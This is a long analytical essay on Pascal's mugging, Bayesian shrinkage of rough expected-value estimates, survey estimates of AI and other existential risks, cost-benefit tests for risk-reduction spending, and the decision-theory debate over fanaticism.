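Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell described a discount of this kind in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). One of his examples compares a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more. The website BeerAdvocate handles the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average of 3.66. By that method, with the same numbers, the new restaurant scores (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13 = 3.97, and the older one scores (200 × 4.75 + 10 × 3.66) / 210 = 4.70.

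Estimates of how much good an action does can be treated similarly. The starting point is a prior, which is a view, formed before seeing the estimate, of how much good such actions usually do. Let the prior be a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The unit of value is then one standard deviation, and about two thirds of actions have a value between −1 and 1. Someone now offers an estimate X, whose error is also normally distributed, with standard deviation s. Bayes's theorem gives a new mean that is the average of 0 and X, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

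adjusted estimate = (0 × 1 + X × 1/s²) / (1 + 1/s²) = X / (1 + s²).

An estimate of 10 with an error of 3 therefore shrinks to 10 / (1 + 9) = 1. Karnofsky assumes that a mugger's estimate X is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, so the error is as large as the estimate. The estimate then shrinks to X / (1 + X²), which is just under 1/X for large X. An estimate of 10^10 with an error of 10^10 shrinks to about 10^−10, so a bigger promise gives the mugger's victim less reason to pay.

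He contrasts this with a more common form of caution, allowing a 99.99% chance that the whole estimate is worthless. Even this severe-sounding discount leaves 0.0001 × X, which is a million when X is 10^10 and keeps growing as X grows.

The result depends on the error growing with the claim. If the error stayed at 3, an estimate of 10^10 would shrink only to 10^9. It is reasonable to assume a large error for a stranger's unsupported claim, but much less reasonable for a forecast that several teams have reached independently. A single estimate of 10 with an error of 10 shrinks to about 0.1. If a hundred independent estimates with that error average 10, the error of the average is only 1, and the adjusted value is 5.

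Karnofsky did not expect people to run the formula on real charities. The prior depends on what an action is compared with, and he saw no agreed way to choose between, say, the average deworming charity and the average charity of any kind. He used the mathematics to defend an intuitive distrust of rough estimates with extravagant conclusions, and said he trusted the intuition more than the mathematics.

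### When the prior has heavier tails

This argument depends heavily on a bell-curve prior. In *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, Kaas (2013) points out that a bell curve makes a value ten standard deviations from the mean about 10^22 times less likely than the mean. Someone who starts with this prior has practically ruled out extreme results before seeing any evidence. Kaas quotes Carl Shulman's objection that vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones, a difference the prior makes almost impossible. Shulman also drew an absurd conclusion from the prior. If humanity has a reasonable chance of a long future, then past efforts to track asteroids were immensely cost-effective. Since the prior rules out immensely cost-effective charities, humanity must be doomed.

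In a comment on Karnofsky's post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that people should shrink their estimates towards a prior. But he thought the right prior for the mugger's case was neither normal nor log-normal (a bell curve drawn over orders of magnitude).

A power law has heavier tails. Suppose the probability that an action does at least X units of good falls in proportion to 1/X^a. A claim k times as large is then initially k^a times less likely but worth k times as much, so the evidence for it must be k^(a−1) times stronger to compensate. In one of Kaas's examples, a is 1.5, one action in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The payoff rises by a factor of 100 while the odds worsen by a factor of 1,000, so the larger claim needs evidence ten times as strong. That is an ordinary requirement. The odds against a particular face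 in a foreign city belonging to an acquaintance may be billions to one, yet a good look is enough to overcome them.

Karnofsky thought the crucial question was whether the probability of having at least a given impact falls faster than the impact rises. In the power law, it does when a is greater than 1. When a is exactly 1, a larger claim needs no stronger evidence than a smaller one. When a is below 1, larger claims have the advantage, and the mugging works again. Solomonoff induction, which Yudkowsky used to set up the original puzzle, has the same problem.

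Kaas argues that a probability has to come from a model of the world, so being able to refuse the mugger is no reason to choose a thin-tailed prior. To find out what someone's prior really is, he proposes an imaginary coin that always lands heads if the extravagant claim is true and is otherwise fair. Each head in a row doubles the odds in favour of the claim. A person who would be undecided after 40 heads must have started at about one in a trillion, and one who started at 10^−20 would need 66 or 67 heads to become undecided.

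The journalist Dylan Matthews, quoted on the blog Slate Star Codex, doubted that anyone understands these risks well enough to tell a reduction with sixteen zeros after the decimal point from one with dozens more. He is surely right, and the coin raises the same difficulty, since few people would have a reliable sense of whether the 60th head or the 200th should convince them. The blog replies that people who worry about AI seldom use such numbers and do not depend on them.

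### What the adjustment defeats

In a post replying to Karnofsky, Kaas argued that only an extreme prior could turn competent work on existential risk from a good use of money into a bad one. One of his examples is a talk that put the benefit of research on AI risk at eight present lives per dollar, roughly 10,000 times the benefit he assumed for international aid. Someone who counted only present lives would prefer aid only if they thought this figure had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

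That threshold is less extreme than it sounds. An estimate made by multiplying several probabilities can be slightly wrong or very wrong, but Kaas treats it as either right or worthless. If six probabilities are each five times too high, their product is too high by a factor of about 16,000.

In the comments, Karnofsky replied that his adjustment rules out supporting a charity that has no strong case for its own effectiveness and argues instead that even a tiny chance of success would be enough. He said he had never thought it ruled out existential-risk work in general. He and Kaas agreed that a vast possible benefit neither disqualifies a project nor shows that it is a good one. They probably disagreed about how strong the rest of the case has to be, and about whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had made a strong enough one.

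Karnofsky also explained that his prior concerned the merit of an action compared with the alternatives, and did not imply that any particular catastrophe was nearly impossible. Suppose one action has a 10^−10 chance of saving 10^30 lives and another has a 50% chance of saving one. Someone who compares them may have overestimated the tiny probability, overlooked the good that the rescued person goes on to do, or both. Either mistake would make the first action's advantage look larger than it is.

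Yudkowsky joined the discussion and also rejected arguments that rely on tiny probabilities, because they leave people indifferent to the facts. So the two sides disagreed less about Pascal's mugging than the title of Kaas's post suggests.

### Four checks on an estimate

Hardly anyone who makes a claim about the end of the world gives a standard deviation for it, but four questions can partly substitute for one.

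**Who is making the claim, and what do they gain?** The mugger gets the wallet, and his word is the only evidence. Astronomers may get a telescope, but other people can check their observations. If someone stands to gain from a claim, that is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it does not refute the claim. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute paid for Kaas's post, for example, but anyone can redo his sums. Critics can also misuse this check. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, discusses a *Nature* editorial suggesting that talk of all-powerful AI suits technology firms because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. He advises decision-makers to disregard attacks on motives unless they bear on the credibility of the advice, since people inconvenienced by a warning have motives of their own.

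**Would the evidence look different if the claim were false?** A liar would give the same speech as an honest mugger, so hearing it barely changes the odds. Kaas gives an example of better evidence that is still too weak. An invention has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worth 100 units, a 50% chance of being worth 1, and is otherwise worthless. An analyst who is right half the time, and otherwise picks one of the three answers at random, reports that it is worth 100. He is four times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false, which raises the probability only to about 4 in 10,000. The modest outcome still contributes over ten times as much to the expected value as the large one. The evidence about asteroids depends much more on whether the threat is real. Large impacts leave traces from which scientists estimate how often they happen, and each search that finds nothing on a collision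 course lowers the estimated risk.

**Do rival hypotheses of equal standing point the other way?** The possibility of a being who punishes payment as heavily as the mugger rewards it would cancel the mugger's offer only if the two were almost exactly equally likely. With 10^40 lives at stake and a chance of 10^−20, the probabilities would have to agree to within one part in 10^20 for the difference in expected lives to fall below one. Kaas asks why they should match so closely, and nobody has a good answer. A better version of this check is to ask what else the money could do. Cohen, who called warnings about AI "rank speculation", imagines a stranded alien who asks for $20 to repair his ship and promises to return with riches for all humanity. Cohen answers that money given to a con artist won't be available when a real alien turns up, so he would like to see some evidence first. This reply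 works for any payoff the alien names, because a real alien could bring the same payoff. Asteroid tracking has no comparable rival, since nobody has a reason to think that it makes an impact more likely.

An action meant to reduce a risk could also cause harm, so the estimate of harm needs checking as carefully as the estimate of benefit. Watching for asteroids is very unlikely to cause an impact, but trying to deflect one might. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, Kent (2026) recalls a dispute about whether particle colliders could create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would set off a runaway reaction and destroy the Earth. Colleagues resisted his point that a bound on the probability has to be multiplied by what is at stake. An upper bound of 2 in 100,000 is compatible with about 100,000 expected deaths, although the true risk could have been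 far smaller or zero.

### A contested estimate: the risk from AI

Advanced AI is a harder case than asteroids or muggers. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so many of the published figures come from asking people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts and other forecasters from May and June 2026. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* covers 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023, and the median answers come from AI Impacts, which ran the survey. The table also includes answers from 59 attendees of a 2026 summit on existential security and from two opposed groups in an earlier exercise with 22 participants.

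| Who answered | Outcome | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow (2026) | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% |
| The same experts, if progress is rapid | As above | 10% |
| AI researchers (2023) | Human extinction or similar, from AI | 5% or more |
| Summit attendees (2026) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, by 2100 | 25% |
| Sceptical group of the 22 | Existential catastrophe from AI, by 2100 | 0.12% |
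| Concerned group of the 22 | As above | 20% |

The highest figure is about 200 times the lowest. Part of the gap exists because some questions ask about extinction and others about a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. Wording also affects the answers, and in the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was phrased. But much of the disagreement is about what will happen. In the 2026 survey, some forecasters expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of the population, and others did not.

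The estimate also depends on who is asked. People who attend a summit on existential security have mostly chosen their work because they think the risk is high. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey, which had produced headlines about a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. In reply to such criticism, AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods, and the survey's own checks found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. But even a representative sample of people who build AI may be poor at predicting what it will do in 2100. Superforecasters have good records on short-range political and economic questions, but they also have little record on questions like this one.

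Naming a frightening scenario in a survey may also make people take it more seriously. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI*, describes a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worries them and found "a very different story". This is a useful corrective, but it doesn't measure how likely researchers think extinction is. A researcher may worry mostly about present harms and still put the chance of extinction at 5%.

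On the four checks, probability estimates for AI risk do much better than the mugger's claim and much worse than estimates for asteroid risk. People with a stake in the answer argue on both sides. Some of the evidence would look different if the risk were low, but forecasters disagree about how to interpret it. Rival hypotheses, including Cohen's AI utopia, are worth considering, and safety work might backfire. The estimates for AI risk are not robust, but they are far from minuscule.

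### Deciding with a number that nobody trusts

Price argues that people still have to use imprecise and contested probabilities whenever they cannot avoid a choice, because doing nothing is one of the options. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. NASA had no large statistical trials to settle the matter, but it still had to launch or wait.

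Price's slogan, "big bang, low bar", means that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. The obvious objection is that a bad enough possible disaster would then rule out almost any action. Price concedes this in general and relies on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm, but he thinks the objection is irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. However, those are baseline risks of disaster, not the chances that a particular effort would prevent one.

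The slogan also leaves out the cost, which affects the break-even probability as much as the stakes do. With 8 billion lives at stake, an inquiry that costs the equivalent of 800 lives breaks even if it lowers the risk by one in 10 million, while the programme that costs 8 million lives needs a reduction of one in 1,000. Price's argument is a strong case for investigating a warning but a weaker one for a large sacrifice, because acting on a false alarm would then be a large loss too.

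Kent sets a stricter standard. Before letting a huge expected value sway them, people should be confident of a lower bound on the probability and an upper bound on the impact, and should have surveyed other hypotheses with an equal or higher expected value. The mugger's offer fails this standard because nothing establishes a lower bound on the probability that he will deliver, and countless other strangers could make the same offer.

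Kent's own proposal also has trouble meeting this standard. He wants more research into physics beyond quantum theory, partly because a discovery there might transform computing and AI while humans can still steer the result. He sees a 1% chance that new kinds of measurement will make computers much more powerful in the medium term. A colleague has bet him 100 cases of wine to one that physics will not go beyond standard quantum measurement by 2040, which makes sense for the colleague only if he thinks the chance that it will is below about 1%. Kent admits he lacks definitive answers to the questions his standard raises, including whether humans would use such a discovery better than AI would, and he wants more research partly to answer them.

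A lower bound can also be too strict a test. Suppose the programme that loses 8 million lives removes a third of whatever extinction risk there is, as it does when it cuts 3% to 2%. If the sceptics' 0.12% is right, the programme saves 0.0004 × 8 billion = 3.2 million lives in expectation, fewer than the 8 million lost. If the concerned group's 20% is right, it saves over 500 million. Someone who insists on the lower bound would therefore reject the programme, even though giving the two groups equal weight yields an expected saving of about 270 million lives. Both results assume that the programme removes a third of the risk, which none of the figures in the table supports.

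## Repeating the calculation without astronomical stakes

The programme's figures count only the 8 billion people now alive. Many arguments for reducing existential risk also count everyone who might live later, which can multiply the stakes by a million or far more. We can test whether such an argument depends on those future lives by counting only the people alive today and checking whether the sacrifice is still worth making. If it isn't, anyone making the argument has to defend both the size of the future they assume and the weight they give it.

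### Two muggings without a liar

Bostrom, who wrote the dialogue about Pascal's wallet, also made one of the best-known arguments from the size of the future. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he estimated that a civilisation descended from ours might support the equivalent of 10^52 human lives. In a passage quoted in Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2019), he concluded that even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being correct, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would do a hundred billion times as much good as saving a billion lives.

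One per cent of 10^52 lives is 10^50 expected lives, and a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is 10^−20, so the product is 10^30 lives. Bostrom gives the result as a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20, which is too low by a factor of ten billion. An error that large would change nearly all ordinary decisions, but it makes no practical difference here, because anyone who would make a sacrifice for 10^30 lives would make it for 10^20.

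Tarsney notes the implication that people should give up chances to do great good now for a payoff with a probability of around 10^−30, or in practice any probability at all. His intuition is that taking such a long shot may be rational but isn't required.

The mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* uses similar reasoning to get a drink. He tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. The only laboratory close to a vaccine belongs to a brewery, which will lose its electricity unless it earns another £2, and only this pub sells its beer. Pascal thinks the probability of the plague is one in a billion and, if the plague is real, the probability of the rest of the story is one in a million. The whole story therefore has a one in a quadrillion chance of being true. With ten quadrillion future people at stake, buying the mugger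 a pint saves ten lives in expectation.

Pascal objects that saving humanity from this plague doesn't save it from later catastrophes. He is 99% sure that one of them will wipe out humanity before the Earth becomes uninhabitable, so the two agree to divide the benefit by a hundred. That leaves a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days, which is still a large benefit for giving a pint.

The mugger explains that Pascal faces the same problem without a mugger, even when choosing where to shop. Driving to one shop rather than another slightly raises the chance of hitting an envoy who is about to conclude a peace treaty. Pascal replies that the other shop's bright orange packaging might make some future leader more impulsive. The mugger points out that the two risks are unlikely to cancel out exactly, so Pascal still has to work out which shop is safer.

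Bostrom's passage, the grocery trip and the pint resemble a mugging because the probabilities are too small for anyone to estimate and the payoffs are so large that a better estimate would hardly ever change the decision. The resemblance doesn't depend on deception. Bostrom is not deceiving anyone, and nobody makes a demand in the grocery trip. Even in the case of the pint, Pascal has already allowed for the chance that the story is a lie, and he has checked the estimates of future population himself.

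Counting only people now alive removes most of this effect. A risk reduction of 10^−20 then saves 8 × 10^−11 lives in expectation. If we value a life at $2 million for illustration, the reduction is worth about a sixtieth of a cent. If Pascal's two shops differ in risk by that much, he can again choose between them by price.

The pint is more awkward because it still passes the test. A 10^−15 chance of saving 8 billion people is worth 0.000008 lives, or $16, which is more than the pint costs. Eight billion lives are large stakes too, so a cheap enough request can pass even at a minuscule probability. But the pint now passes by a much smaller margin. With ten quadrillion lives at stake, the benefit was $20 million, and the decision would have been the same if Pascal's probability had been a million times too high. Counting only people now alive, he should keep his money if the probability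 was ten times too high. He made up both of his probabilities on the spot, so an error of that size would not be surprising. Even when a request passes the test, then, it is still necessary to check where the probability came from.

### The modest version in money

At $2 million each, 8 billion lives are worth $16 quadrillion. Dividing the cost of a $1 trillion programme by those stakes gives a break-even probability of 1 in 16,000.

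The same calculation is easier to judge for one person. If everyone alive shared the cost equally, each would pay $125 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 16,000. People make roughly this kind of exchange when they buy a smoke alarm. The total of $16 quadrillion is more than a hundred times what the world produces in a year, so nobody could pay it, and it makes sense only as a rate for small changes in risk.

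The value per life is open to dispute. The programme breaks even at a probability of 1 in 1,600 if a life is valued at $200,000, and 1 in 80,000 if it is valued at $10 million. None of these probabilities is close to minuscule, and none depends on a view about the far future.

A proposal can fail this test without being a mugging. If the trillion dollars lowered the risk by only 1 in 100,000, the benefit to people now alive would be $160 billion, about a sixth of the cost. The programme would break even if 50 billion lives were at stake instead of 8 billion, which is roughly everyone now alive plus the next three centuries of births at today's rate. That assumption about the future needs defending, but it is far smaller than assuming 10^52 lives.

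### What a government would pay

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies the test to the United States. They think the argument from future generations proves too much, because it would also justify extreme burdens on people now alive for minuscule reductions in risk, which no democracy would accept. They ask instead what the government should spend if it treats catastrophes the way it already treats road accidents and pollution.

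They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates for the risk over the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Combined, these come to about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

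Shulman and Thornley's proposals include prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring waste water for new pathogens, taking missiles off hair-trigger alert and research on AI safety. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. For 330 million Americans, each with at least a 5/9 chance of dying if the catastrophe happens, that saves about 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and the benefit comes only after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit falls to $646 billion. About 80% of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, and that share alone exceeds the cost.

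On these assumptions, the package must lower the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600, to break even. Although the package costs less, this is a larger reduction than the 1 in 16,000 required above, mainly because the calculation ignores everyone outside the United States.

The assumption most open to challenge is that the package would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge set of worlds that fit our present evidence, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in every 1,000. This would mean removing about a twentieth of the risk they assume, which is plausible but still a judgement. Their own best guess of the reduction is five times higher. The argument about pandemics is better supported. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance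 of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the measures would have to remove a fifth of an observed risk.

A project that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, though not for a group of countries that shared the bill. The result also depends on the value placed on a year of healthy life. At $100,000 per year, the benefit of the original package is $412 billion, barely above its cost. At the older medical standard of $50,000, which Shulman and Thornley consider out of date, the benefit would be half as much and the package as a whole would not be worth its cost.

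Refuges fail for a different reason. A well-stocked bunker might let a few survivors rebuild civilisation, but it would save hardly any of the people now alive. Shulman and Thornley think the government should spend only as much on refuges as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of the distant future. If each American would pay $5 a year, that would be $1.65 billion a year.

They also argue that leaving out astronomical stakes makes less difference to policy than one might expect, because the best measures are justified anyway, and adopting them weakens the case for the rest. Suppose that a dangerous pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is then 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of spread, and early detection would halve the chance that a spreading pathogen causes a catastrophe. Either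 measure alone would reduce the risk by half a percentage point, but once one is in place, adding the other would reduce it by only another quarter of a percentage point.

### What a model of AI spending recommends

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones considers AI alone. He starts from the pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly GDP of $85,000 per head. If the danger comes once in the next ten or twenty years, spending 5% to 10% of income a year could be reasonable, provided the money removed the whole risk.

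His model drops that proviso. People divide their income between consumption and safety until a single moment of danger, and they place no value on anyone born later. In the baseline case, the danger is ten years away and has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Safety spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk. Jones values the life an average American would have left after that decade at about 120 years of consumption. Removing all of the removable risk is therefore worth 0.01 × 0.5 × 120 = 0.6 of a year's GDP.

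Let W be this value, ξ the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and T the number of years before the danger. In the model, the best amount to spend is zero if, approximately,

ξ × T × W < 1.

The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year. Spending fails the test if it is one-fifth as effective, which lowers the product to 0.6, or if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, which lowers it to 0.3. Jones also ran ten million simulations with varied assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs, but it was zero in 33.1% of them.

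These recommendations, from a March 2025 draft, look too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, but by Jones's own figures, removing *all* of the removable risk is worth only 0.6 years. The model appears to count the safety gained from ten years of spending but subtract only one year of lost consumption. If people bear the cost in all ten years, T drops out of the condition and the baseline product is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the best amount to spend is zero.

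Spending can still meet the corrected condition, for example with an initial risk of 5%, where W is 3 and the product is 1.5. It can also do so if safety work is more effective than Jones assumes. In his baseline, $400 billion, or about 1.4% of a year's American GDP, would lower the risk by roughly 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to reduce risk by about twenty times as much, though they spread it over several kinds of risk. The two papers use similar values for a life, and neither relies on the value of future generations. Whether the spending is worthwhile depends mostly on how much safety the money can buy, which is an ordinary empirical question.

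### How much future there is to lose

Calculations of this kind count extinction only as 8 billion deaths. Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone, and held that the second would be many times worse. If we count only present lives, it is about 1% worse. People who agree with Parfit will want to include the future in the calculation, and will then have to estimate how much of it humanity is likely to reach.

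The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that anyone who thinks existential risk is high should expect a short future. He starts with a simple model, due to Ord, in which every century that humanity survives has the same value v and every century carries the same risk of extinction r. If humanity gets through the present century, it gains v for this century, has a 1 − r chance of gaining v for the next, a (1 − r)² chance for the one after, and so on. The sum is

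v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r.

Now suppose that an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. It raises the chance of surviving the century by fr, so it is worth

fr × v/r = fv.

If r is 20% and f is 10%, the risk this century falls from 20% to 18%. Survival is worth five centuries of value, so reducing the risk by two percentage points is worth 0.1v, a tenth of the value of one century. The level of risk cancels out, so halving a 20% risk is worth as much as halving a 2% risk. Eliminating this century's risk would be worth only v.

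Perhaps later centuries will be better or more populous. If their values grow linearly, as v, 2v, 3v and so on, surviving this century is worth v + 2(1 − r)v + 3(1 − r)²v + …, which adds up to v/r². The same action is then worth

fr × v/r² = fv/r.

In the example, this is 0.02 × 25v = 0.5v. If values grow with the square of time, it is 4.5v. The level of risk no longer cancels out, and a higher risk makes the action less valuable. In a post with the same title, Thorstad concludes that someone who thinks the risk is 100 times greater than he does should be 100 times less enthusiastic about reducing it by a given fraction.

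Lasting reductions in risk help less than one might hope. A commenter on Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the paper calculated that, in the constant-value model, an invention that permanently halved a 20% risk per century would raise the expected value of the future from 4v to 9v.

### If the danger passes

The standard reply is what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that the risk will stay at 20% for only a few centuries, while humanity learns to handle powerful technology, and then fall to a very low level. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1% per century, the 10% cut is worth 16v. If the later risk is 0.01%, it is worth 160v. But if the danger lasts fifty centuries, the cut is worth 0.1v at either later risk, because humanity will almost certainly die out before it reaches safety.

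Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Both can expect long and happy lives if they survive. The first should invest heavily in surviving the weekend. The second has almost no chance of surviving the year and is better off enjoying the time that remains.

He doubts that our situation is like the weekend. Hopes that humanity will grow wiser lack detail. He thinks Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk fades, is a better argument. But in that model the danger comes from consumption, whereas the risks people fear most come from technology. Settling other planets would do little to protect us from engineered diseases or hostile AI.

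Several readers of Harris's summary thought he had left out the main reason for expecting safety: a well-designed AI might control the other risks. Harris sets this possibility aside in a footnote. One reader, Wei Dai, asked what could keep the risk at 10% per century for ever, given that an advanced civilisation could build defences against every known threat. That would require a danger with no affordable defence, and he put the chance that one exists at perhaps 20%. The commenter who had worked out the 9v told another reader that expecting AI to lower every risk to almost zero for the rest of time "seems like wishful thinking".

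*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* objects that the hopeful view can dominate the calculation even if nobody is confident of it. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to a future in which the risk falls, after two centuries, to one in a million per century. The 10% cut is worth about 16,000v in that future. Multiplied by 1%, this is 160v, or 1,600 times the 0.1v of the simple model. The future's expected value stays small only if one is almost certain that lasting safety will never come, and it is hard to see what could justify that certainty.

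The objection succeeds against anyone who relies on the constant-risk model alone, but it restores a vast future by drawing nearly all of the value from one hopeful scenario. That scenario's 1% probability is not minuscule, so this is not yet a mugging. It could become one if someone cut the probability to one in a billion and compensated by imagining a safer and longer future, at which point nothing in the calculation would depend on evidence.

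### Who needs the large number

Suppose a century holds 10 billion lives. In Thorstad's simple model with a 20% risk, surviving this century is worth 50 billion lives. The table shows how many lives three actions save in expectation as the stakes shrink.

| Lives at stake | Bostrom's reduction (10^−20) | The pint (10^−15) | A programme that lowers the risk by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
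| 10^50 (1% of Bostrom's 10^52) | 10^30 | 10^35 | 10^48 |
| 10^16 (Balfour's mugger) | 0.0001 | 10 | 100 trillion |
| 50 billion (Thorstad's simple model) | 5 × 10^−10 | 0.00005 | 500 million |
| 8 billion (people now alive) | 8 × 10^−11 | 0.000008 | 80 million |

Every column shrinks by the same factor, about 10^40, from top to bottom. Even in the bottom row, the programme saves ten times as many lives as the 8 million it loses, so its supporters can accept any row. But only the top row can justify a real sacrifice for Bostrom's reduction in risk.

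In Thorstad's model with linear growth, a high level of risk shortens the future and so makes a proportional cut in risk less valuable, but it makes the same cut more valuable for people now alive. A 10% cut saves 16 million of them in expectation if the risk is 2%, and 160 million if it is 20%.

The size of the future matters most for proposals that narrowly fail the present-lives test. Counting only people now alive, the trillion-dollar programme that lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000 is worth a sixth of its cost. It exactly breaks even with 50 billion lives at stake, as in the simple model, and it is worth many times its cost if there is a fair chance that the danger will pass.

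## What to do if the probability really is tiny

After the earlier checks, someone may still face an offer like the pint, where the probability is around one in a quadrillion, better evidence is unlikely to turn up, and the expected benefit exceeds the cost only because the payoff is enormous. The remaining question is whether to follow expected value at all.

### Fanaticism, and the trades that lead to it

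A person who always follows expected value, and who puts no limit on how good an outcome can be, has to accept fanaticism. Fanaticism is the view that for any finite good v, however large, and any probability ε above zero, however small, there is some finite good V such that a chance ε of V is better than v for sure. The size of V can depend on v and ε, just as Bostrom's mugger sets the prize after learning what Pascal would give up and how likely Pascal thinks he is to be paid.

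Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* begins with a donor who has $2,000. She could spend it on bednets, which would certainly prevent one death from malaria. She could instead fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Its expected value is higher even if that chance is one in 10^100 and the bednets would save a billion people. The same is true if the number of happy lives is finite but large enough. Wilkinson's own intuition is "surely not", but he defends the view that the research is the better choice.

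His defence doesn't assume expected value. Fanaticism is a weaker claim, since it requires only that some prize be large enough, without specifying how large. The main argument for it uses a series of trades, which *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) presents as a story. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and works with probability 0.999. The man accepts, and the devil offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of winning by a thousandth. After 50,000 trades, the man has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and he dies that night.

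The same steps apply to any sure good. If a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slight fall in its probability, then some prospect with a slightly lower probability is better than the sure good, another with a slightly lower probability still is better than that one, and a finite number of such steps leads down to any probability above zero. If "better than" is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C, the last prospect is better than the sure good.

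Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features: it is reckless (their word for fanatical), timid, or intransitive. A theory is timid if, however small a fall in probability must be to count as slight, there is some prize for which no increase would make up for a slight fall. Someone with intransitive preferences can like each ticket better than the one before and still like the first better than the last, so the devil could trade him through the whole series and back to the first ticket, charging a small fee each time. Some philosophers reject transitivity, but Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave that option to others and concentrate on recklessness and timidity.

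*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) also offers no easy way out, arguing that nobody can satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism in full generality. The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) is more relaxed, holding that people may set the theory aside when enormous values make it break down. Most people would probably treat the mugger this way in practice. But this doesn't help them decide where the theory starts to break down, and someone who dislikes the programme's cost could claim that it does so at a probability of 1%.

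### What a fanatic has to accept

The most common objection to fanaticism is that it is absurd. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are poor evidence, and cites experiments. Jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. Many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. Some would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These results weaken the intuition against paying the mugger, though they don't show that it is wrong. They do more to weaken the case for dismissing the programme because a 1% chance feels negligible.

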